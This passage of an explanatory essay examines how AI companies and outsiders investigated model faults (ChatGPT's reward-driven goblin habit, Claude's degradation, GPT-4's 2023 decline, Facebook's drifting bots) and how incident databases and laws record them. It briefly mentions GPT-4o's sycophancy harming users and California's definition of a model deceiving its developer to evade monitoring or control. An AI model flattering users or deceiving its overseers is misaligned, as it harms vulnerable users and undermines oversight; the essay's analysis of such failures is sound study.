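The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the creature answers higher on average in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That figure is a share of datasets, not of individual goblin answers, and it doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

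OpenAI did not say how many datasets there were, but the smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring the creatures. If each dataset had been equally likely to go either way, at least 16 of 21 would favour the creatures about 1.3% of the time. A company that searches through many reward signals will sometimes find one that looks suspicious by luck. But luck is an unlikely explanation in this case, because ChatGPT's public answers had pointed to Nerdy before OpenAI examined the rewards.

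### How goblins spread beyond Nerdy

A third of the goblin mentions came from conversations without the Nerdy personality, although the Nerdy reward had applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI therefore tracked goblin mentions during training, both with and without that prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions with the prompt had tripled from 300 to 900 per 10,000 answers, mentions without it might have tripled from 3 to 9. If the model had learned to talk about goblins only when told to be nerdy, mentions without the prompt would not have increased.

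OpenAI concluded that the evidence "suggests" the habit had transferred from Nerdy training. It also described how the habit could reinforce itself. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, the simpler method that Gwern thought Microsoft had used for Sydney. If some of those answers mention goblins, the next model learns from them directly, with or without a Nerdy prompt. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin", as well as too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

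An experiment inspired by the goblins partly supports this account. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt and then tested them under others. After training with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Llama-3.1-8B used the word in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. After training with a prompt for a playful mentor, which resembles Nerdy, the habit was mostly confined to that prompt, where the rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than under the others.

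That result makes direct spread from Nerdy look less likely than OpenAI's account implies. But Zhao and colleagues also trained models in two stages, first with no special prompt and then with one. When both stages included training on goblins, the average gap shrank from 63.5 points to 4.8. This is closer to the reuse of old answers that OpenAI described, where goblins get into general training data and stop depending on a prompt. The models were far smaller than OpenAI's and learned from examples rather than from a reward, so the experiment can't show how much each route contributed to ChatGPT.

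OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, which had produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions, in March 2026, and mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped as expected. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. That is decent evidence that the habit had become part of the model. An explanation in November might have kept the goblins out of GPT-5.5's training data.

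As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. People found the instruction within days of the model's release, and OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April, after the jokes had spread. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) repeated the figures accurately but wrote that OpenAI had "found" the transfer, whereas OpenAI had written that the evidence "suggests" it.

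### Goblins before GPT-5.1

OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins "may have started earlier" than November 2025. For *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), the blogger Ace Linguist searched one user's old chats and found "gremlin" on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" on 27 March 2025. GPT-5 also used "gremlin" in August 2025. The blogger suspected the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people call themselves goblins and gremlins, because OpenAI had reportedly made deals in 2024 to train on text from both sites.

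A few old sightings of the words don't contradict OpenAI's explanation. Both words are ordinary in casual English, and the blogger noticed them mainly in casual chats. A reward can only strengthen something the model already writes now and then, so the model may have picked up the words from social media, and the Nerdy reward may have later made them more frequent. OpenAI explains the increase but not why this reward favoured goblins over, say, wizards.

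The company also did not report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. Its evidence about this harmless habit is mostly correlational, but it is more than the company published about GPT-4o's flattery, for which it never showed a comparison of scores.

### Complaints that Claude had got worse

Anthropic's 2025 investigation of Claude started from a vaguer complaint than the one about "goblin", a word that is easy to count. Users said that Claude's answers had become worse, in different ways and on different days. The company eventually found three faults in the systems that run the model.

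| Fault | When it was active | What it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August |
| A wrong setting let very unlikely characters into answers | 25 August to 2 September | Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 throughout |
| A shortcut for finding the likeliest next words sometimes failed | 25 or 26 August to 4 September, and to 12 September on Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

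The routing fault rarely affected customers who reached Claude through other companies. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. The wrong setting, which could put a Thai word in the middle of an English answer, affected only customers who used Anthropic's own service. Two people could therefore post conflicting accounts online that were both accurate.

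On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed its traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and complaints jumped the same day. Anthropic admitted it did not immediately connect the two because the change looked ordinary.

In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude sometimes lost the most probable next word, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they removed it because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. This exposed the shortcut fault, a second and deeper problem that the workaround had hidden. The O-ring engineers Vaughan studied had drawn similar false confidence from a successful fix.

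Anthropic's account of this fault became more cautious during the investigation. An early notice, which Willison (2025) quoted on 9 September, said the fault had affected some requests to Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. Three days later, an update in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added Opus 3. But the post-mortem on 17 September confirmed only Haiku 3.5 and said the fault "could have" affected the others, because engineers had been unable to reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Latour and Woolgar noted that statements can move back towards conjecture, and this is a rare example from an AI company.

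The post-mortem also leaves some of the first complaints unexplained. Complaints began in early August, when the only known fault affected fewer than one in a hundred Sonnet 4 requests. That fault can't explain reports that Opus had got worse in the first three weeks of August, which perhaps came from just an unlucky run of answers. Many individual complaints may therefore have been wrong, even though the complaints as a whole were right.

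### The complaints of spring 2026

Claude Code's users experienced a similar decline in spring 2026. The causes were a lower default reasoning level, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. These changes affected different groups of customers on different dates, so the overall effect again looked random. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not tell the complaints from normal variation.

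Nolan (2026) reported on the anger in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April. By then, Anthropic had reversed the change to the default and fixed the bug, and it had not yet added the instruction, so an up-to-date copy had none of the three faults that day.

The bug had passed several human and automated code reviews, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm it. Anthropic believes it also caused a seemingly unrelated complaint, that customers were using up their allowance too fast, because each time the tool discarded old reasoning, the system had to process the conversation again instead of reusing stored work. Someone who filed one complaint under quality and the other under billing could easily have missed the connection.

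In both years, Anthropic denied weakening Claude on purpose, and its post-mortems describe mistakes. But Anthropic lowered the default deliberately, and announced the change inside the product as a way to make answers faster. It later called the change "the wrong tradeoff".

### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

In the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that GPT-4 had gotten worse. A popular theory was that OpenAI had weakened it to cut computing costs, which OpenAI denied. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off.

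Then three researchers at Stanford and Berkeley published what looked like proof. In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, both of which OpenAI still offered to developers. In one test, they asked each version whether a number was prime. In *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem…*, Confino (2023) reported that accuracy on this test had fallen from 98% to 2%.

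In Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor found that every number in the test was prime. When they tested both versions on 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime". On a test made up only of primes, a program that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "not prime" would score 0%, although neither checks whether a number is prime.

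Chen and colleagues revised their paper in October 2023, adding 500 numbers that were not prime. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%, but by less than they had first reported. In their data, the March version recognised about 70% of the added numbers as not prime, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of the non-primes in that range are even or end in 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30 so that nobody could tell the answer from the last digit. A model that checked the last digit and otherwise guessed "prime" would get about 67% of the random numbers right and almost none of Narayanan and Kapoor's. The March version's results were close to that in both tests.

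The June version seems to have lost even this modest skill, or stopped using it. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to think step by step, its answers averaged 638 characters in March and 3.9 in June, roughly the length of "[No]". The instruction raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0% but did not help the June version.

The revised paper also reported a decline on a second maths test, so the drop was not just a product of the first test's odd choice of numbers. The second test asked GPT-4 to count "happy" numbers. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the June version again gave short answers without any working.

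The coding test, by contrast, penalized formatting. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran correctly without editing fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The prompt asked for "the code only", but the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. People find these marks convenient, but they make the code fail if a computer runs the whole answer. In a recount quoted on OpenAI's developer forum, in *GPT-4 has been severely downgraded (topic curation)*, 35 of the 50 June programs passed once the marks were removed, against 26 of the 50 from March. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in their revision, where the score without the marks rose from 52% to 70%. GPT-4 had become better at writing these programs, although it followed the prompt less closely.

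Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished what a model can do with the right request (its *capability*) from what it does with a given request (its *behaviour*). They argued that the paper showed a change in behaviour and no loss of capability. That seems right, and Matei Zaharia, one of the paper's authors, confirmed that the team was not alleging deliberate weakening. But the distinction doesn't help someone whose software broke in June, as Narayanan and Kapoor also pointed out. They suggested that such changes might be what frustrated users had noticed. GPT-4's users were right that the service had changed, but the paper didn't support the story that OpenAI had made the model stupider to save money.

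### The bots that invented a language

The story of Facebook's negotiating bots moved much further from its evidence. In June 2017, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues) described programs that bargained in English over books, hats and balls. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised by reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for getting good deals.

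Bots can negotiate good deals without using good English. When the researchers let both bots keep learning from each other, the bots' messages drifted away from human language. The researchers therefore kept one bot fixed, so that the learning bot had to negotiate with a partner that still wrote like a person. They also gave the learning bot a round of imitating people after every four rounds of practice for reward. The paper describes the drift in a sentence or two, as a technical nuisance with a known remedy.

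Some of the dramatic language came from Facebook itself, which wrote in its 14 June announcement that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating". A month later, the magazine Fast Co. Design printed an exchange in which a bot called Bob wrote "I can can I I everything else" and another, Alice, replied that balls "have zero to me to me to me". The magazine also explained that the researchers had chosen to require plain English.

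Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI* (2017) traced how the story then spread. Elon Musk called AI an existential risk on 15 July, and he and Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled about it in public ten days later. On 29 July, the website Inquisitr reused the exchange between Bob and Alice and compared it to the *Terminator* films. Tech Times linked to Inquisitr the next day, the Indian news agency IANS cited Tech Times, and most Indian news outlets took the story from IANS. By 1 August, people in several countries had read that Facebook had shut down its AI because the bots were talking in their own language.

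Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told Snopes there had been "no panic" and that the project was still running. The team wanted bots that could talk to people, so it had changed the reward and stopped the experiments in which the bots didn't do that. Lewis said that if this counted as shutting down AI, researchers did so every time they stopped a job on a computer. His colleague Dhruv Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible".

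Most parts of the false story had some basis. The bots' messages did stop making sense to people, and Facebook did stop those experiments. Writers added the claim that the researchers had acted out of fear. The Week's *Facebook shuts down experiment after AI invents own language* stated in its text that worry had nothing to do with the decision, but a reader who saw only the headline would have assumed the opposite. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* quoted the robotics professor Kevin Warwick, who warned that such bots "could be lethal" if they controlled something physical. The Facebook bots could only divide up items such as hats, though his warning may have been reasonable for military machines.

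The correction did reach some later writers. *If software is narrative*, an academic article on the early chatbot ELIZA, opens with the Facebook story to argue that stories about a program can exaggerate what it does. Facebook's bots and OpenAI's goblins also had rather similar causes, since in both cases a reward unintentionally made strange language more likely. Facebook's researchers noticed the drift during their experiments and corrected it before they published their work and before the press got the story wrong.

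### What investigators could count, compare and search

A complaint was much easier to settle when it contained something to count. OpenAI could count mentions of goblins as soon as a researcher suggested it. Anthropic could not directly count how often answers were "worse", but it could count Thai characters in English answers, and it has since added an automatic check for unexpected characters. The misrouted requests were harder to confirm because they left nothing similar to count in the text.

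A count also needs a suitable comparison. In November, OpenAI compared mentions of goblins before and after a launch and found an increase, but its source became clear only in a later comparison between personalities. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-4 but at first left out the numbers that would have shown whether a model was only guessing. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that the frequency of a verbal tic means little unless we know how often people would use the same word for the same purpose.

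Outsiders did unusually well in the GPT-4 dispute because they had the same material as the researchers. OpenAI still offered the March and June versions, and Chen and colleagues had published their questions and GPT-4's answers, so Narayanan and Kapoor could rerun the test within days. But OpenAI kept such versions for only a few months, and companies sometimes change a model without changing its name. Wu and colleagues record that the Chinese company Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro and three days later, on 25 September 2026, replaced it under the same name with a version that repeated itself less.

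Old conversations can partly replace old models if the company keeps them and lets its staff use them. OpenAI could search ChatGPT's past traffic for mentions of goblins. Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not sent in as feedback, so the engineers often couldn't see the bad answers they were trying to explain. Loosening those rules would weaken protection for people who tell Claude private things. An automatic count reveals less about each person than an engineer reading chats does, but somebody must first know what to count. Anthropic credited users who sent in specific examples with helping it find the faults.

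Training data was the hardest evidence to get. OpenAI could search GPT-5.5's training examples for mentions of creatures, while Ace Linguist could only guess about Tumblr's role. OpenAI could probably test that guess with a similar search of GPT-4o's training data.

These successful investigations are a selected group. Anthropic and OpenAI both published their explanations after many people had complained or joked in public, and both chose which evidence to include. A company that found an embarrassing fault before anyone else noticed could fix it and say nothing, and outsiders couldn't count it as a success or a failure.

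## What do incident databases keep, and what do they drop?

After a fault becomes public, researchers may look it up in an incident database instead of reading the original coverage. Human editors write the main entries in the AI Incident Database, a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, while the OECD's incident monitor relies mostly on software. Both condense many articles into a few lines, and doubts about the cause can easily be left out.

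### From articles to a record

The AI Incident Database keeps its sources separate from its own account of an event. A *report* is a source, such as a news article or court filing. Editors store its full text, and the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells them not to paraphrase or "improve" it. An *incident ID* is the editors' record of the event, to which they can attach any number of reports.

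For each new incident, an editor writes a title, chooses a date and writes a description of about 500 characters (roughly 80 words). The description covers what happened, how AI was involved and who was harmed. The editor also lists the system, its developer, the organisation or person who used it, and the people it allegedly harmed. The editor should use the date of the harmful event, or of the first harm in a long episode, and should use an article's publication date only as a last resort.

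The database keeps the full text of an article, including any statement that nobody knows why a chatbot misbehaved. But people searching the database first see the title and description, which may not include that statement.

### Which complaints qualify

Besides incidents, which require an alleged harm or near harm, the database recognises issues and variants. An *issue* is a possible harm that has not happened or that nobody has detected, such as a weakness that researchers have demonstrated only in a laboratory. A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident, with similar causes and similar harm. A second article about the same event counts only as another report.

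Editors decide whether AI was implicated by applying a *but-for* test: they ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If a company's AI department leaks staff records because of ordinary access-control mistakes, the leak fails the test because no AI contributed to it.

The test is deliberately easy to pass. The AI doesn't have to be the main cause or have a technical defect, and the "system" can include rules, databases and human operators as well as the model. Grok's praise of Hitler passes whether the cause was old instructions, the published prompt or the model's training, because all of these belong to the system. It passes even if users provoked every reply. The test can therefore establish that AI was involved in an incident but can't help anyone choose between explanations.

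Most weak signals never enter an incident database. Atherton and McGregor tell editors that a false or offensive answer does not qualify by itself, and that they should look for consequences such as psychological injury or someone relying on the answer. They also normally exclude degraded performance. Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney, the complaints about Claude and the sightings of goblins would probably not have qualified when they first appeared.

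That rule is sensible for a collection of harms, and without it the editors would have more complaints than they could handle. But the database can't show how often early complaints prove right, because it leaves out most of those that came to nothing. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat its counts as safety rates.

### Four difficulties

Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, reviewed more than 750 incidents to find those that strained the editing rules. They sorted the problems into four overlapping groups but did not count the incidents in each.

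The first is unclear timing. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to families being falsely accused of tax fraud. It is unclear when the faulty part of the algorithm came into use, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care.

The second is repetition. A translation program or chatbot can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way, and several crashes can involve the same model of car, with no technical details to tell them apart. The database introduced variants partly to handle such cases.

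Harm can also spread across a society without an identifiable victim. YouTube reportedly recommended videos alleging election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. This could damage public debate even if nobody could identify a viewer harmed by a particular video.

The last difficulty is missing facts, which Paeth and colleagues classify as either unavailable or unattainable. Tay's logs are unavailable to the public, but Microsoft may still have them. If a company never recorded a conversation, or someone destroyed the record, the facts may be unattainable even for an investigator with legal powers. The answer to the but-for test can also be unattainable, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI.

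GPT-4o's sycophancy raises all four difficulties. It is unclear when it began, many users had similar conversations, a small effect on millions of people would be hard to see in any one person, and nobody can know which crises would have happened anyway.

Paeth and colleagues acknowledged that the database's core editing method "does not explicitly address such uncertainty". They looked for help to the database's taxonomies, which are sets of labels that outside groups and its own contributors add to the records.

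### Known and potential causes

Of the taxonomies, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) focuses most on causes. Pittaras and McGregor presented it in a February 2023 workshop paper, *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*. An annotator identifies what the system was for, then looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose to help infer how the system was probably built and which technical failures could have caused the harm.

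In the worked example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software mistranslated his post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and the Hebrew version read "attack them". Articles about the arrest established that the system was for translation, and one mentioned that Facebook had recently moved to neural networks. Knowledge of similar cases then suggested biased or limited training data as possible causes.

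The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential", links it to passages in the reports and explains the choice in a comment. In the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were "potential". Annotators listed an average of 3.8 technical causes per incident, which is closer to Cook and Woods's second stories than to first stories that blame a single culprit. But the annotators worked mostly from press reports, and their lists may partly reflect what usually goes wrong with such systems.

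Looking up earlier cases could also spread an accepted account to new incidents. If annotators had labelled Tay as a chatbot corrupted by its users, that label would become a suggestion for the next abusive chatbot. The comments and linked passages help guard against this by letting a later annotator check what the label was based on.

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a known failure as one that "almost certainly" contributed to an incident and a potential failure as one that "probably" did. There is no label for a failure that is only possible or one that has been ruled out. When an incident has two potential failures, both may have contributed, or only one may have and the annotator couldn't tell which. The annotator could clarify this in a comment, but a researcher counting labels would miss it.

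In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 188 incidents with GMF labels, at most a quarter of the database. Pittaras and McGregor had estimated that labeling an incident took 20 to 30 minutes while annotators were still inventing labels, and 3 to 5 minutes once suitable labels existed. Labeling the remaining 560 or so incidents would have taken about 47 hours at five minutes each, or 280 hours at thirty.

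The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* still includes GMF, and GMF's page lists Pittaras as the maintainer. But the Grok record from July 2025 has no GMF labels, so it's unclear whether anyone still applies them to new incidents.

### What editors may do with a doubt

The current editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026, addresses uncertainty more fully than the method Paeth and colleagues described. Its governing principle is that editors record public allegations without deciding whether each one is true.

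Atherton and McGregor link the wording of an incident's title to the kind of evidence behind it. Editors use "reportedly", "allegedly" or "purportedly" when a claim rests on a source's word or a pending lawsuit. If a company admits the event, editors should state it directly but stay cautious about any disputed cause or harm. They can state a court's or regulator's formal finding as fact, but if a case settles without an admission, they still treat the claims as alleged.

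Editors must also keep guesses about motives and unsupported technical claims out of the description. Under this rule, an editor could not have written that Tay had "internalized" the trolls' language without attributing the claim to someone. But when a cause is disputed, the rule also makes it easiest for editors to leave the cause out.

The guide has no field for rival explanations. The closest is an optional editor's note, which Atherton and McGregor want used sparingly. They suggest it for, among other things, a date that was hard to choose or disputed AI involvement. The latter covers a dispute about whether a video was made with AI, but not one about whether Grok's prompt or its training was at fault, because nobody doubts that AI was involved there. An editor could mention competing causes in the description, since its suggested pattern ends with an "evidentiary qualifier, when important",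 but nothing prompts editors to do so.

Editors can attach new reports to an incident record at any time, but they should rewrite the description only if the new information changes the essential event, the harm or how AI was involved. Dated notes about investigations or corrections are optional. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors should revise, reclassify or remove the record.

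Atherton and McGregor also warn editors about hindsight bias and tell them to preserve the chronology and "distinguish what was known at each stage". A warning may not be enough, since people in Fischhoff's experiments who were told to disregard an outcome still judged it much as before. Dated notes written at the time would be a stronger defence because they don't depend on anyone's memory.

### Labels and summaries written by software

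Software adds some of the labels in the AI Incident Database. One set, based on a list of AI risks compiled at MIT, covers who or what the sources present as the main cause and whether the outcome was intentional.

Two copies of the AI Incident Database's Tay record disagree on the main cause and the outcome. The page with the older title, "TayBot", gives the main cause as "AI" and the outcome as "Unintentional". The Japanese page, *インシデント 6*, gives them as "Human" and "Intentional". Both pages list the same 28 reports, so new reports can't explain the difference. Judging by the titles, the Japanese copy seems to be the later one.

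Either answer is a fair reading of coverage that blamed both Microsoft's chatbot and the trolls who abused it. But the main dispute about Tay is whether users or Microsoft's system caused the posts, and neither copy shows that the answer was in doubt. A researcher searching for accidents would find Tay in only one of the copies.

Totals can hide this kind of instability. By one count, the AI Incident Database had 560 incidents labelled unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 other. Suppose that running the software again reversed 10% of the labels in each of the two large groups. About 56 incidents would change to intentional and 42 to unintentional, leaving 430 labelled intentional. That total would change by only 14, although 98 records would have the opposite label.

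The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses much more automation, with software that collects news articles from around the world and classifies them. A "hazard" is roughly what the AI Incident Database calls an issue. The summary in OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026), marked "AI generated", states that the chatbot's interactions "directly triggered these harms". AI Incident Database's *Report 6693* lists a similar group of cases under the title "Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions".

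In Latour and Woolgar's scheme, the OECD summary is a bare assertion, while the other title still has a modality, or qualifier, and fits the evidence better. The OECD page carries a notice that its information should not be reported as the organisation's official view, but readers learn to skip general disclaimers of this kind.

The monitor also handles general research more loosely. OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) summarises studies from MIT and Stanford and attributes psychological harm and some suicides to chatbots' excessive agreement. Editors at the AI Incident Database would normally file a study of a general pattern as an issue, unless it identified particular events.

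One advantage of the monitor is that it publishes a reason for classifying each article, so readers can see why the software called a case an incident and disagree with it. In OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man* (2025), the reason given for a Futurism article is that the AI's "malfunction or design" had "played a pivotal role in causing the harm". The phrase "malfunction or design" leaves open whether the sycophancy was a mistake or a deliberate feature, a question that later lawsuits raised. But the reason concerns only whether the article meets the definition of an incident, so it did not need to include other explanations for the man's delusions.

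### Tay, Sydney, GPT-4o and Grok on record

The table compares the AI Incident Database's records of the four main cases with the two OECD entries on ChatGPT and delusions, which overlap with the wider GPT-4o story.

| Record | Cause | Doubt that remains | Later material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (Incident 6) | None in the description; the machine-written label varies between "AI" and "Human" | "Allegedly" in the newer title | A new title; articles up to 2020 among the 28 reports |
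| Sydney (Incident 503) | None in the title | "Reportedly" in the title | Seven reports |
| GPT-4o (Incidents 1192 and 1253) | ChatGPT's answers, with no mention of an update in either title | "Allegedly" in both titles | The New York Times investigation, attached to both |
| Grok (Incident 1146) | None in the description; the machine-written label is "AI" | "Reportedly" in the title and description | xAI's new filters in the description; its explanation only in an attached report |
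| Two OECD entries on ChatGPT | "Directly triggered" in one; "malfunction or design" in the other | A notice that software wrote the summary; the word "or" | Several articles grouped in one entry, each with its own reason |

The editors left the popular explanations out of both Tay's and Grok's descriptions, but the titles hedge claims that hardly anyone disputes. The newer title on AI Incident Database's *Taybot* page is "Microsoft's TayBot Allegedly Posts Racist, Sexist, and Anti-Semitic Content to Twitter", although Microsoft apologised for those posts in 2016. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146* similarly describes Grok as "reportedly" posting praise of Hitler, which xAI has admitted. Under the 2026 guide, editors would state both events directly and hedge only the causes. Latour and Woolgar usually saw hedges removed over time, but an editor seems to have added one to Tay's title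 years later, and it doesn't tell readers what is uncertain.

Lack of space can't explain the omission. Tay's description is about 190 characters long, and an editor could add two sentences and keep it to about 300: "Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Some posts repeated users' words on command; the cause of others is disputed."

The older labels on Tay's record are not much help either. One classifies the failure as all three of specification, robustness and assurance, meaning roughly that the system had the wrong aim, couldn't cope with its surroundings and escaped proper control. Another gives the data that Tay used or learned from as "Twitter users' input", which could support the popular explanation but also fits Smerity's argument that Microsoft had trained Tay on old tweets before launch.

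An incident's attached reports can preserve doubts, but only if someone attaches the ones that raise them. The 28 reports attached to the Tay incident include a Wired article that opens by calling it "near-impossible" to determine exactly what went wrong, as well as The Verge's early article and IEEE Spectrum's later, more confident one. They do not include the posts by Thomas, Ottenheimer or Smerity, who had examined Tay's tweets and questioned whether it had learned much that day. All three were bloggers, and editors looking for established sources could easily have missed their posts.

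A large number of reports doesn't show how much evidence there is, either. The 34 reports on Grok include several articles on Musk's claim that users had manipulated the chatbot and one on xAI's later explanation, so a reader who looks through them can find both. But they also include a round-up of late-night comedy and two copies of the same New York Times column, one of them a machine translation.

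*Microsoft*, the company's page in a developers' copy of the database, dates the Sydney incident to 14 February 2023, almost three months after Gupta's complaint. That date is defensible if the incident is the set of public threats in February, but it leaves the earlier warning out of the timeline. The AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Bing Chat* page lists only a copyright lawsuit, so a reader who looks there won't find Sydney's threats.

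The records involving GPT-4o are organised by harm, which separates the incidents from their possible causes. Editors attached the New York Times investigation to two records, one about the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine and another about mental health crises. The article belongs in both because it covers much more than the update that OpenAI withdrew. But a reader who goes from the record of Raine's death to the article's account of that update could easily connect the two, although OpenAI released the update about two weeks after he died.

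## What must companies report, and who checks their account?

Incident databases depend on what companies and journalists choose to publish, but laws in Europe and the United States now require AI companies to report some incidents to officials. The laws differ in which systems they cover, how much harm an incident must involve, and how sure a company must be of the cause before it has to report.

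### Europe

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to *high-risk* systems, which the Act defines mainly by use, such as hiring staff, marking exams or controlling a power grid. Providers of these systems must report any *serious incident*, meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights.

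The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a company to report once it has established a causal link between its system and an incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and then to investigate. Until it has informed the authorities, the company must not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later study of the causes. This would help with a problem in several earlier cases, where the company changed the system before outsiders could test it. But the rule refers only to investigations, so it might not stop a company from rolling back an update to protect users.

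An organisation using a system takes on the provider's duties if it can't reach the provider or gets no answer within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as "an early warning system" for harmful patterns. A company has to give this warning only after someone has been harmed, though it may still be early for future victims.

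It is uncertain how much Article 73 covers yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, an unofficial guide, gives 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date, but the Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone most duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. The EU has since amended the Act, and if the delay applies, few systems may require reporting for now.

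Another part of the Act covers general-purpose models such as GPT-4o. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, adds the details. Its signatories also promise to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model.

### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws, defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

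- somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

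A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over a billion dollars in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to the legal research institute LawAI. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies much less time to report one than California does.

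| Rule | Time limit | Certainty about the cause | Contents | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or disrupted infrastructure | Reasonable likelihood, or suspicion after a death | No list in the article; the Commission has drafted a template | The first report may be incomplete, but a complete one must follow |
| EU code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Reasonable suspicion | Chain of events, harm, and an analysis of the root cause | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution |
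| SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not stated; the time runs from "discovering" the incident | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | The company may file an amended report |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | The governor's office has described the time as running from when the company determines that an incident occurred | Largely follows California | Largely follows California |

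The Commission announced its template in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), almost two months after the Act's deadline for the guidance.

The European rules deal with doubt about causes better than California's do. Two of California's four definitions of an incident require something to have caused death or injury, so a company that isn't sure whether its model caused an injury could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident yet. California's report also has no section for rival explanations, and a company that later finds its first explanation was wrong may amend the report but doesn't have to. A separate rule forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

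The public would learn little from the reports, because California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals and summaries, starting in 2027.

### Sydney, GPT-4o and Grok under these rules

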